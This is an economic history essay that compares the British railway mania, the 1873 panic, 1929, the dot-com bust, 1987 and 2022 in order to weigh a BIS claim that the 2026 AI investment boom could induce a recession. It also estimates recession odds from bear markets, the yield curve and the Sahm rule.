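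The BIS makes the stronger claim because its claim is about cause, and a recession can follow a boom without being caused by it. Testing that claim requires knowing what companies built, who paid for it, which indicator turned first, how far shares fell, and what else was going wrong when the economy shrank.

The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. BCA Research's *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) examined several investment booms, "all of which turned into busts", and predicted in November 2025 that the AI boom would end within 6 to 12 months. In late October 2026, about two weeks before that period ended, the four largest hyperscalers' results showed their spending still rising. A sample of only busts will show that booms end badly, so a fair sample also needs the 1987 crash and the 2022 fall in technology shares, neither of which was followed by a recession.

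### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had 2,240 miles of railway in 1844 and 6,621 in 1850. Promoters proposed far more than anyone could build. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) cites an estimate by *The Times* that 1,263 new schemes appeared in 1845 alone.

Private investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, paid for nearly all of Britain's railway boom in the 1840s. Campbell and Turner went through the subscriber lists that Parliament printed and found that merchants had pledged 31 percent of the capital, while women and clergymen had pledged 1.2 percent, so the popular picture of ruined widows and clergymen is mostly wrong.

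These investors could take large risks with little cash, because a new company asked for only a tenth of the share price at first and called for the rest as it built its railway. A £2 deposit on a £20 share doubled in value to £4 if investors came to think the fully paid share would be worth £22. If they thought it would be worth £18, the deposit was worth nothing, and the company could still demand the other £18. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that this arrangement enlarged the boom and that the later calls for money pushed share prices down.

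Railway share prices fell first. Campbell and Turner's index peaked on 8 August 1845 and stayed close to its high for two months. The Bank of England raised its interest rate on 16 October, and by the end of November the index was down 18 percent. It reached its low in April 1850, 66 percent below the peak.

Railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. That year the railways employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the mania. As the new lines opened, they competed for business that was growing more slowly than the track. The table uses figures from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012).

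| | 1845 | 1850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 6,621 | +161% |
| Revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,080 | −40% |
| Total revenue | £8.8m | £13.8m | +56% |

Railway shareholders lost about two-thirds of their money even though customers were spending 56 percent more on railways. The lines also usually cost 50 to 100 percent more to build than the roughly £20,000 a mile that promoters had promised. AI investors could suffer similar losses despite rapid revenue growth if data centres multiply faster than revenue.

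Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that trustworthy figures at the time showed there would be too little demand. Prices may instead have fallen for a rational reason. As a technology spreads through the whole economy, investors can no longer diversify away its risks, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) tested this idea and found little evidence for it.

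Railways were only part of the reason for the economic crisis of 1847. According to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, harvests failed in England and Ireland in 1846, and paying for imported food drained gold from the Bank of England. The Bank raised interest rates in April 1847 and again in August. Grain prices then fell on hopes of a good harvest, ruining more than fifty merchants who had bet on high prices. In October several banks closed, and the panic eased only after the government let the Bank issue notes not backed by gold.

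The blog treats the failed harvest and tight money as the immediate causes and the railway collapse as background. Railway companies were still calling for cash in 1847, when credit was scarcest, so they probably made the squeeze worse. The downturn also hurt the railways, and Campbell's website, Railway Mania, lists it as one reason their profits fell so far.

### The same technology with different lenders

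Britain also had railway booms in the 1830s and 1860s, which gives historians a rare chance to compare booms in roughly the same technology. The 1830s boom was huge and wildly speculative, but Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, found that it was profitable for investors. Its success did not protect the British economy from a slump in the late 1830s, caused partly by a financial panic in the United States in 1837.

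In the 1860s banks lent heavily to the railways. When the boom collapsed, they were left with bad loans and cut new lending, which deepened the downturn, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. *A History of UK Banking Crises*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, counts bank failures year by year and finds a critical mass of them in 1866 but not in 1847. After true banking crises, real GDP contracted by more than three percentage points.

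### American railroads and the panic of 1873

American railroad companies laid more than 30,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1873, much of it through thinly settled areas that did not yet have enough traffic. They relied on bonds more than British companies had, and sold many of them in Europe.

The bond market weakened first. In May 1873 the Vienna stock exchange crashed, and European investors became less willing to lend abroad. According to EconoFact, many railroads went bankrupt when companies offered more bonds than investors wanted. On 18 September the bank Jay Cooke & Company closed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days.

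American share prices, most of them for railroads, lost nearly half their value between 1872 and 1877. Railroad construction fell further, from around 7,000 miles a year at its peak to under 2,000 in 1875. The workers and ironmakers who had supplied the railroads lost that business while banks were calling in loans.

The NBER dates the contraction from October 1873 to March 1879. It lasted 65 months, about three times the 1854 to 1919 average of 22 months given in HET Website's *The US Business Cycle*. The slump may have been much shorter. Joseph Davis measured physical industrial output in *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790s* (2006) and put the low in 1875. Prices kept falling for years afterwards, so dollar figures look worse than physical output.

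The panic of 1873 fits the BIS's argument better than most of the BIS's own examples. Railroad finance collapsed first, and within weeks investment fell and banks failed.

### The shares of the 1920s

In the 1920s American companies built power stations, car factories and radio networks. Many investors borrowed from brokers to buy these companies' shares, and by early October 1929 the loans came to about $8.5 billion, or 8 percent of annual GDP. A buyer who put down $25 for a $100 share lost everything if the price fell by a quarter. The broker would usually sell the share before that happened, which pushed prices down further.

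The Dow peaked on 3 September 1929 and fell 89 percent by July 1932. RCA, the leading radio company and the most fashionable technology stock of the time, lost more than 95 percent of its value.

The NBER dates the peak in US economic activity to August 1929, a month before share prices peaked and two months before the stock market crash. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since early 1928 to restrain speculation, and homebuilding had been falling since the mid-1920s. The crash therefore can't have started the recession, though it may have made an otherwise ordinary one worse.

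In *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), Christina Romer found that after the crash households sharply cut purchases of cars and other durable goods, while spending on everyday items held up much better. People do this when they fear for their incomes but haven't yet become poorer, because they can put off buying a car but not food. Her finding fits Shiller's view that fear did more damage than the losses.

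Much of the later collapse came through bank failures, about 9,000 of them between 1930 and 1933. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for allowing the money supply to shrink by about a third. Output fell by more than a quarter, and unemployment reached roughly 25 percent. Electrification is a weak explanation for the collapse, since power companies kept building into 1930.

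### Dot-coms and telecoms

There were two booms in the late 1990s, one among internet start-ups and the other among telecom companies. The start-ups spent their shareholders' money on websites, computers and advertising, and most made little profit. The telecom companies ran up huge debts and laid thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), by Elise Couper, John Hejkal and Alexander Wolman of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces the telecom boom to deregulation in 1996, better technology, and forecasts of demand that proved far too high.

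Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, made a particularly harmful forecast. They told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. At WorldCom's rate, traffic would grow 158-fold in two years instead of fourfold, so a carrier that believed the forecast would build almost 40 times the capacity it needed. Even at the true rate, demand was growing very fast, as it had for the railways.

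An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 percent of its value in nine months, according to the book *Bubbles and Crashes*. The wider market fell more slowly. Over two and a half years, the S&P 500 dropped by a little under half and the Nasdaq by 78 percent.

The signs turned in roughly this order:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1999 to May 2000 | The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent |
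| March 2000 | The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 peaked |
| During 2000 | The average spread on junk bonds rose from about 5 to about 9 percentage points |
| June to September 2000 | Industrial production peaked (the month depends on later revisions) |
| Late 2000 | Business investment peaked |
| January 2001 | The Federal Reserve made its first rate cut |
| March 2001 | The recession began |
| November 2001 | The recession ended, in the same month that the NBER announced its start |
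| October 2002 | The Nasdaq reached its low |
| Summer 2003 | Employment reached its low |

Share prices gave about a year's warning of the 2001 recession, credit somewhat less, and investment only a few months, but few people acted on these signs. James Stock and Mark Watson examined the forecasts in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?* (2003), another Richmond Fed study. In late 2000, professional forecasters still expected the economy to grow around 3 percent in 2001, but it grew only about 1 percent. Share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates pointed to slower growth, but other indicators that had worked in earlier recessions gave little or no warning.

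Suppliers were surprised too. Cisco, which made network equipment, kept expanding through most of 2000 because customers were ordering more than it could deliver. Orders collapsed around the turn of the year, and in spring 2001 the company wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory. Some of the orders had come from telecom companies and start-ups that soon ran out of money. *Railway Mania*, FocusEconomics' comparison of the two booms, notes that Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks all went bankrupt.

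### What caused the recession of 2001

The 2001 recession was mild by the usual measures. GDP fell by only a few tenths of a percent, and unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in March 2001 to 5.5 percent in November. But the recovery was so weak that unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3 percent. American employers cut about 2.7 million jobs in all, more than a million of them after the recession ended. San Jose, the centre of Silicon Valley, lost nearly a fifth of its jobs.

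In *The 2001 Recession* (2003), Kevin Kliesen of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that business investment and exports had led the downturn, while households kept buying goods and homes. This pattern was unusual. When high interest rates cause a recession, homebuilding is normally among the first things to fall, because most buyers need a mortgage. Homebuilding held up in 2001, so high rates were probably not the main direct cause.

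They may still have mattered indirectly, by helping to end the rise in share prices. Dot-coms and young telecom companies depended on selling new shares and bonds, and had to stop spending when investors stopped buying. Older companies had different reasons to cut back. Many had replaced their computers early for fear that old software would fail on 1 January 2000, and didn't need new ones for several years. Oil prices had also more than doubled since early 1999. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 hurt travel and spending, but the recession had begun six months earlier.

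The evidence fits the BIS's claim fairly well, since technology investment peaked before the economy did and then fell the most. But it does not show how much of that fall came from lower share prices and how much from overbuilding, since a carrier with 40 times the capacity it needs will stop laying cable whatever its share price.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that American growth slowed more after the dot-com boom than after any of the other investment booms they studied, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. One reason may be that companies of all kinds were buying computers and software in the late 1990s. Almost all AI investment comes from companies that produce information technology, so a bust now might start in fewer places. It could also start faster, because a handful of boards decide most of the spending.

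### Why it was not worse

The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* argues that the dot-com boom had the mildest aftermath of the great technology bubbles because policy softened the downturn. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001, and to 1 percent by mid-2003. The federal budget swung from surplus to deficit, which the article counts as a stimulus worth 5.5 percent of GDP.

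That figure overstates what the government did to fight the recession. Part of the swing was tax revenue lost as incomes and share prices fell, and much of the swing came after November 2001. The rate cuts did more, because cheap loans helped keep people buying cars and houses while companies were cutting investment.

Few banks got into trouble, which probably helped as much. Most of the losses fell on shareholders, and on bondholders who could wait. The Economist argues that the economic damage is limited when many investors each lose a little, as in the dot-com bust and the American electronics boom before it.

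The Daily Star blames the low interest rates after the dot-com bust for the housing boom that ended in the crisis of 2008. Economists still dispute this. John Taylor of Stanford has argued that rates stayed too low for too long, while Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, put more weight on lax mortgage lending. If Taylor is right, some of the economic damage from the dot-com bust came seven years later, in the 2008 crisis.

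### Two falls without a recession

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value between August and early December. The American economy grew by more than 4 percent in 1988, and the next recession began in July 1990, nearly three years after the crash.

Little spending or investment depended on the gains that the 1987 crash erased. Share prices had soared in the first eight months of the year, so the fall took them back roughly to where they had been in January, and few households had had time to adjust their spending to the gains. Business investment had not boomed either. It had fallen in 1986, after oil prices collapsed, and was barely growing. On the morning after the crash, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, and short-term interest rates fell.

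The 2022 decline looks more like a technology bust. The Nasdaq fell 36 percent between November 2021 and December 2022, and Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value. Investors had expected pandemic online habits to last, and technology companies had hired and built on the same assumption. The Federal Reserve was also raising its interest rate from near zero to more than 4 percent, which lowered the present value of profits expected far in the future.

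Early estimates showed GDP shrinking in both of the first two quarters of 2022, which led many newspapers to speak of a recession. The NBER never declared one, because employers added more than 4 million jobs that year. Households still had savings from the pandemic, and most homeowners had fixed-rate mortgages. Technology companies laid off many workers, but other employers were short of staff.

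Financial trouble did reach part of the banking system. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after technology start-ups withdrew their deposits, partly because investors had stopped giving them new money and the bank had lost heavily on bonds. Regulators guaranteed all its deposits within days. Without that guarantee, the 2022 fall in technology stocks might have been followed by a recession.

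*Boom and Bust*, a history by William Quinn and John Turner, includes the British bicycle mania of the 1890s among its twelve bubbles. Cycle shares more than tripled in early 1896 and lost over 70 percent of their peak value by the end of 1898, while the British economy kept growing. Bicycle factories were too small a part of the economy for the crash to matter much. All twelve bubbles burst, but not all of them became financial crises, according to a CFA Institute review of the book.

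### The BIS claim against the evidence

Investment eventually fell after all four booms the BIS names, and a downturn came with or near each fall. The word "inducing" fits the dot-coms well. It fits less well in the 1840s, when the failed harvest was at least as important as the railways, and in 1929, when the recession began before the crash.

The canal boom is also a mixed case. The BIS probably means the American boom, since the *Annual Economic Report 2026* lists a 1960 study of American canals among its sources. State governments paid for those canals largely by borrowing. Financial panics in 1837 and 1839 stopped the borrowing, and eight states later defaulted. Overspending on canals contributed to the depression that followed, but so did a fall in cotton prices and a shortage of gold and silver at the banks.

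The BIS gives little evidence of its own for the claim. Its chart compares how quickly investment grew in each boom but contains no figures for output or jobs. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper published in July, says more cautiously that excessive investment makes a boom "prone to a disruptive end".

Recessions were also so common in the nineteenth century that one would often have followed a boom by chance. Britain had one about every four years between 1817 and 1908, according to Economics Observatory's *Three centuries of UK business cycles*. If a new recession had a one in four chance of starting each year, 58 percent of three-year periods would include the start of at least one (1 − 0.75³). The timing of the downturn, two years after the railway peak, is therefore weak evidence that railways caused it. The evidence is stronger for the dot-com boom, because American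 recessions had become much rarer by then.

The study by Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS is a better test because it was not limited to technology booms with famous crashes.

| Investment boom | End of boom in the study | Recession within about a year? |
|---|---|---|
| American oil | 1981 | Yes, though very high interest rates were the main cause |
| Japanese commercial property | 1991 | Yes |
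| American technology | 2000 | Yes |
| Australian mining | 2012 | No |
| Canadian oil | 2012 | No |
| American shale oil | 2014 | No |

On average, GDP growth was more than one percentage point slower in the year after these booms than during them. That slowdown matters, but an economy growing at 3 percent can slow to 2 percent without a recession. Half the booms in the study ended without one. Australia's mining boom was over five times as large relative to GDP as AI investment was in mid-2025, but the central bank cut interest rates, the currency fell, and homebuilding and exports made up for some of the lost mining investment.

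### What separates harmful busts from harmless ones

| Episode | First sign to turn | Fall in shares | Investment boom to unwind? | Who took the main losses | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Share prices | 66% | Very large | Individual shareholders | Crisis two years after the peak, with a failed harvest |
| American railroads, 1873 | Bond sales | Nearly 50% | Very large | Bondholders and banks | Long and severe |
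| Shares of the 1920s | Economic activity, then shares | 89% (Dow) | Large | Shareholders, then banks | Began before the crash, then became the Depression |
| Dot-coms and telecoms | Share prices | 78% (Nasdaq) | Large | Shareholders and bondholders | Mild, a year after the peak |
| Crash of 1987 | Share prices | About 33% (S&P 500) | None | Shareholders | None until 1990 |
| Technology shares, 2022 | Share prices | 36% (Nasdaq) | Moderate | Shareholders | None |

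The size of a fall in share prices is a poor guide to how badly the economy will suffer. British railway shares fell further in the 1840s than American shares did after 1872, yet the American slump was worse. The Nasdaq fell nearly as far after 2000 as the Dow did after 1929, but the recession that followed was mild, unlike the Depression.

The worst slumps were those in which banks lost money. Banks failed in both of the severe American slumps, and the contrast between the British railway busts of the 1840s and 1860s suggests that this was not a coincidence. Companies had been building on a large scale before 2001 but not before 1987, which helps to explain why only 2001 brought a recession. The outcome also depends on whether the rest of the economy can make up for the decline, as American employers did in 2022, and whether the central bank is free to help. In 1847 a law limited what the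 Bank of England could do until the government suspended the law.

Six cases can't show how much each feature matters, because the worst busts had several at once, but they do suggest which features to look for in the AI boom. AI investment is already a larger share of GDP than telecom investment was, and outside lenders are financing more of it, though nobody knows how much of the risk has reached banks. The Federal Reserve has room to cut interest rates, but with inflation above its target, it may be slower to do so than in 2001. Households are also more exposed because shares make up a larger part of their wealth than before the dot-com crash, according to the BIS.

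The Economist compared ten bubbles on factors including what set them off, how much companies built, how long the assets lasted and who invested. By its "rough-and-ready reckoning", an AI bust would rank behind only the three giant railway busts of the nineteenth century. It counted the short life of AI chips against the boom, because a bankrupt railway leaves usable track for decades. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner say bubbles can be useful by leaving such assets behind, encouraging new businesses and funding technology that cautious investors would not. But they and Odlyzko were much less enthusiastic when Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked them about the cheerful view that Britain at least got its railways.

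## How often falling share prices are followed by recession

Share prices fall far more often than the economy does. Popik's *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions* traces the joke in its title to a September 1966 *Newsweek* column by the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson was exaggerating. Five American recessions had begun since the start of 1945, but the S&P 500 and its predecessor had been through only five bear markets, so he must have counted smaller falls to reach nine.

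### American bear markets since 1945

The table lists falls of at least 20 percent in closing prices, next to the months in which the NBER says economic activity peaked.

| Shares peaked | Fall in the S&P 500 | Recession began | Months after the share peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1946 | 27% | None for over two years | |
| June 1948 | 21% | November 1948 | 5 |
| August 1956 | 22% | August 1957 | 12 |
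| December 1961 | 28% | None | |
| February 1966 | 22% | None | |
| November 1968 | 36% | December 1969 | 13 |
| January 1973 | 48% | November 1973 | 10 |
| November 1980 | 27% | July 1981 | 8 |
| August 1987 | 34% | None | |
| March 2000 | 49% | March 2001 | 12 |
| October 2007 | 57% | December 2007 | 2 |
| February 2020 | 34% | February 2020 | 0 |
| January 2022 | 25% | None | |

Eight of the 13 bear markets came with a recession. Four other recessions, in 1953, 1960, 1980 and 1990, began without a bear market, although shares fell 19.9 percent in 1990.

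Small choices like that one change the count. The Manila Times' *Bear markets and recessions* (2020) cites Steve Liesman of CNBC, who in 2016 counted 13 bear markets and seven recessions within 12 months of them. The table has the same seven recessions up to 2016 but only 11 bear markets, so Liesman probably included two declines that fell just short of a bear market.

Deep falls in share prices have been better warnings of recession than shallow ones. Five of the six falls of more than 30 percent came with a recession, compared with three of the seven smaller ones. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) counts only five falls of more than 25 percent since the middle of the twentieth century, apparently because it uses monthly figures, which miss brief plunges. Of those five, only the 1987 fall passed without a recession. But nobody knows how deep a fall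 will be until it reaches its low, on average 12 months after the peak (Fortune, 2022), and a recession can itself make the fall deeper.

The bigger problem is that bear markets have come too late to warn of a recession. The eight recessions began on average about eight months after shares peaked, but in none of the eight cases had shares fallen 20 percent before the month in which the recession began. In 2008 they had not fallen that far until July, seven months into the recession. A bear market has therefore been a fairly good sign that a recession was already under way.

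The autumn 2026 sell-off does not belong in the table because the S&P 500 fell only about 12 percent from its October record. If a recession followed after the average delay, it would begin around June 2027.

### Working out the odds

The chance of a recession after a bear market depends on three numbers: how often recessions begin, how often a bear market comes with one, and how often a bear market comes without one. Suppose a recession begins in 15 percent of years, a bear market precedes 60 percent of recessions, and a bear market also occurs in 15 percent of other years. In 100 years there would be:

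- 15 recessions, 9 of them after a bear market
- 85 other years, 12.75 of them with a bear market

The chance of a recession after a bear market is then 9 / (9 + 12.75), or about 41 percent. That is nearly three times the base rate, but a recession is still less likely than not.

Actual figures from the United States can replace these assumptions. Recessions began in 12 of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, or 15 percent. Eight of those recessions came with a bear market. There were five other bear markets in the 68 years in which no recession began.

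| Figures used | Recession begins, per year | Bear market with a recession | Bear market in other years | Chance of recession after a bear market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 15% | 60% | 15% | 41% |
| American record, 1946 to 2025 | 15% | 67% | 7% | 62% |
| Assumed, with the base rate since 1983 | 9% | 60% | 15% | 28% |

The second row is higher mainly because false alarms have been rarer than assumed. But it overstates how useful the signal is, because it counts bear markets as correct warnings even when investors could recognise them only after the recession had started. The last row shows the effect of a lower base rate. Only four recessions began between 1983 and 2025, and if they stay that rare, a recession is much less likely to follow the same signal.

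In the American data, 4 recessions began in the 67 years without a bear market, a chance of 6 percent. That is only mildly comforting in December 2026, because share prices have usually fallen by 20 percent only at a late stage.

### Smaller falls

A 2011 column on VoxEU, an economic research website, examined smaller falls in share prices, using data from 1970 onwards for the G7 group of large rich economies. In the United States, a new recession began in about 4.5 percent of quarters. The chance was around 20 percent after the average level of share prices in a quarter had dropped by 5 percent or more, adjusted for inflation, and close to zero otherwise.

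These figures imply that big drops happened almost once a year and that four out of five were false alarms. If nearly every recession began in a quarter with a big drop, and a fifth of big drops came with a recession, then big drops must have occurred in about 22 percent of quarters (4.5 percent divided by 20 percent).

With shares tumbling in August 2011, the column's model estimated a 38 percent chance that an American recession would start that quarter. The next American recession began in 2020. One miss at those odds does not refute the model, but it shows that even an eightfold rise in risk can leave the outcome uncertain.

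Share prices helped to predict recessions in France, Japan, Britain and the United States, but not in Canada or Germany. In Italy, other financial measures predicted them better.

The November 2026 sell-off was probably too short to count as a big drop by this measure, because a few days of very low prices have little effect on a quarter's average.

### Crashes and depressions around the world

Eight American cases are too few to say much about the worst outcomes, but *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (Barro and Ursúa, 2009) uses long records from 25 countries. It defines a crash as a loss of at least 25 percent on shares, after inflation and including dividends, over one or more years, and a depression as a fall of at least 10 percent in consumption or GDP per person. Such a depression is much worse than the recession of 2007 to 2009, when American GDP fell about 4 percent.

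"Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions" identifies 195 crashes and 84 depressions. Of the crashes, 58, or 30 percent, occurred in the same year as a depression or in an adjacent year. Wars explain many of these pairs, because they damage both economies and stock markets. Outside wartime, 20 percent of crashes came with a depression, and 3 percent came with a depression of at least 25 percent.

In a revised version of their study covering 30 countries, Barro and Ursúa estimated the peacetime chance at 22 percent. It rose to 46 percent when the crash came with a currency or banking crisis during a period of global distress. This fits the historical pattern that busts do the most harm when banks are in trouble.

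Barro and Ursúa call Samuelson's joke "extremely clever and extremely misleading". They accept that crashes are much more common than depressions, but note that depressions rarely happen without a crash. The chance of entering a depression in any given year was 3.7 percent, but 1 percent if there was no crash.

Only two of their seven American crashes up to 2006 came with depressions, in 1917–21 and 1929–33. Four of the other five came with ordinary recessions, the exception being 1939–41. The definition of a crash explains much of this pattern. It requires a total loss of at least 25 percent after inflation, measured from the end of one year to the end of another, which excludes brief scares such as the American crash of 1987. The fall in American shares in autumn 2026 is still far from a crash by that standard.

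### Shares and houses

House price crashes have usually done more harm than share price crashes. Thomas Helbling and Marco Terrones compared the two in a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2003), using about four decades of data from industrial countries. These are their main results, as summarised in Builder's *Bubble Redux*.

| | Share busts | Housing busts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fall that counted | 37% | 14% |
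| Typical fall | 45% | 30% |
| Frequency in one country | Every 13 years | Every 20 years |
| Length | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Lost output | 4% of GDP | 8% of GDP |

The lost output is a shortfall from the economy's previous growth path, so it can occur without a recession. An economy growing 3 percent a year would expand by about 7.7 percent in two and a half years. With a 4 percent shortfall, it would still expand by about 3.4 percent.

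The IMF said housing busts did more damage than share busts because they had "greater effects on consumption and banking systems", the Sun Journal reported at the time. Even the average for share busts may overstate the damage from a technology crash. Helbling noted in the IMF's *Transcripts of video presentations on the analytical chapters* (2003) that the downturns after 2000 had been mild compared with those after other share busts.

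*What Happens During Recessions, Crunches and Busts?* (Claessens, Kose and Terrones, 2008) identified 122 recessions in 21 countries between 1960 and 2007, or about one every eight years in each country. A third of the recessions overlapped with share busts, defined as the worst 25% of all share-price declines. As in Terrones's earlier work, recessions that came with a housing bust or a severe shortage of credit were deeper than others, while share busts were less consistently linked to output.

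Most share booms do not end in a bust. Michael Bordo said in the IMF Survey's *Is "benign neglect" the right response to asset price booms?* that he and Olivier Jeanne had found 24 share booms in 15 countries since 1970, of which only four led to busts, compared with 11 of 20 property booms. Greenwood and colleagues found a much higher crash rate, 53 percent, for the steepest run-ups in single industries. AI shares resemble those industries more than they resemble a national market.

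*Measuring the Macroeconomic Risks Posed by Asset Price Booms* (Cecchetti, 2008) found that three years after house prices had stood 10 percent above trend, output was on average 1.4 percent lower relative to its own trend. Share booms had no such average effect, even though the method picked out only booms that later reversed. But the worst outcomes after share booms were worse than usual, and somewhat more so in countries such as the United States, where companies rely on financial markets instead of banks.

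### Why borrowed money makes a bust worse

An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, while one who owns them outright can wait for a recovery. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of assets, has borrowed $80 million to buy them, and has agreed to keep the loan at or below 80 percent of the assets' value. If prices fall 10 percent, the fund has $90 million of assets but only $10 million of its own money, which is enough to support $50 million of assets under the agreement. It has to sell the other $40 million, or 44 percent of its remaining assets.

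If the fund had borrowed $50 million under a 50 percent limit, the same fall would force it to sell only $10 million of assets. Each forced sale lowers prices further and may push other borrowers over their limits. Households and companies in the same position cut their spending to repay debt, and banks with bad loans lend less to everyone.

*Leveraged Bubbles* is the best-known test of this idea, and Jordà, Schularick and Taylor summarise it in their later paper, *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016). They used records from 17 advanced economies since 1870 but left out the years from 2007 so that the global financial crisis would not drive the results. They defined a bubble as an unusually large rise in prices that ends in a fall of at least 15 percent, and compared how GDP per person changed after different recessions.

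| Type of recession | First year | Five years after the start |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble, average credit growth | Down about 1% | Up about 7% |
| Share bubble | Down about 2% | Up about 4% |
| Housing bubble with fast credit growth | Deeper than a normal recession | Still below the starting level |

For share bubbles, fast credit growth beforehand made no statistically significant difference. The danger from borrowing appeared in housing, where most buyers have a mortgage, whereas few savers borrow to buy shares.

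The AI boom has features of both groups. Share prices have risen, but companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which are partly a form of property. A fall in the value of data centres would hurt lenders in a way that a fall in Nvidia's shares would not.

A study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that fast-growing business debt is also a warning sign. When credit and asset prices had both risen quickly over three years, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three was 40 percent, compared with 7 percent in normal times, according to Harvard Magazine (2021). But the finding concerns total borrowing by businesses or households, so rapid borrowing by a few dozen AI companies may not raise the total fast enough to meet the study's criteria.

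### Shares that fall because a recession is coming

Jordà and colleagues counted 65 recessions since the Second World War, of which 41 (63 percent) came with a bubble of some kind. This share is close to the 60 percent assumed in the calculation above, but it is not the chance that a bubble leads to a recession, because it leaves out bubbles that were not followed by one. It also does not show that the bubbles caused the recessions. They warn that a fall in share prices "could reflect the markets' response to a recession caused by other factors".

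Share prices can fall before a recession without causing it. For example, a company that pays a dividend of $10 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require a 10 percent return. If they learn that a recession will halve the dividend for the next two years, its value falls by 9 percent, to about $91. The recession would still come if the government bought enough shares to hold the price at $100.

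The example also shows that a short recession justifies only a modest fall in share prices. For prices to drop 30 or 50 percent, investors must also fear lasting damage to profits or demand a much higher return for bearing risk.

*Harbingers of Recessions* (Bluedorn, Decressin and Terrones, 2014) explains how a fall in share prices could itself weaken the economy, by making households poorer, discouraging companies from investing and reducing the value of borrowers' collateral. The paper's statistics for the G7 between 1970 and 2012 cannot separate these effects from investors correctly anticipating recessions, but they do confirm that share prices are among the most useful predictors. When a model using share prices compared a quarter just before a recession with an ordinary quarter, it rated the first as riskier about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

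Why recessions tend to follow falls in share prices matters little to a forecaster as long as old patterns continue, but it matters a good deal when a fall has an unusual cause. If past falls predicted recessions because investors had noticed weakness across the economy, a fall caused by OpenAI's missed revenue target is weaker evidence about the economy, and the historical odds are too high. But if the falls themselves caused much of the economic damage, the odds also apply to a fall in AI shares, and could even be too low because Americans now hold more of their wealth in shares.

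### The yield curve

The most popular alternative to share prices as a recession signal is the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government bonds. Long-term rates are normally higher, and the curve is called inverted when they drop below short-term rates. This can happen when investors expect the central bank to cut rates, which it usually does when the economy weakens. An inverted curve is also a sign that current interest rates are high enough to slow borrowing.

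Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin turned the gap into a probability in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions* (1996).

| Ten-year yield minus three-month yield, percentage points | Chance of recession four quarters later |
|---|---|
| 1.21 | 5% |
| 0.76 | 10% |
| 0.22 | 20% |
| −0.17 | 30% |
| −0.82 | 50% |
| −2.40 | 90% |

In a second paper, from 1998, they tested many indicators on data that had not been used to build their models. Share prices helped predict recessions one to three quarters ahead, but beyond one quarter the yield curve was the best single predictor.

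Xinhua reported that on 4 December 2026 the ten-year yield was 5.02 percent and the two-year yield 4.8 percent, a gap of 0.22 points. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep raising rates, so the three-month yield was almost certainly lower than the two-year yield. The gap between the ten-year and three-month yields, which Estrella and Mishkin used, must therefore have been wider than 0.22 points. For a gap that wide, their table puts the chance of recession below 20 percent.

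The yield curve has lost credibility as a predictor of recession because it was inverted from late 2022 until late 2024, the longest such spell in decades, and no recession followed. A positive gap between long-term and short-term yields can also mislead. If ten-year yields rise because investors fear inflation, the gap widens and the estimated risk of recession falls, even though data centres and houses have become more expensive to finance.

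Bluedorn and colleagues found that recession risk was highest when a large fall in share prices coincided with an inverted yield curve and falling house prices. The yield curve was not inverted in early December 2026.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule in 2019 for recognising a recession soon after it starts. The rule signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. It relies on the tendency of unemployment to keep rising once it has risen noticeably, because people who lose their jobs spend less and other employers then lay off workers.

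The rule was far from being triggered in November 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, down from 4.1 percent in October and the lowest since January 2025, so no three-month average in the previous year can have been below 4.1 percent. September's rate would have had to be at least 5.7 percent to raise the latest average to 4.6 percent and trigger the rule.

The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024. Many immigrants had started looking for work, which raised the unemployment rate without mass layoffs. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun.

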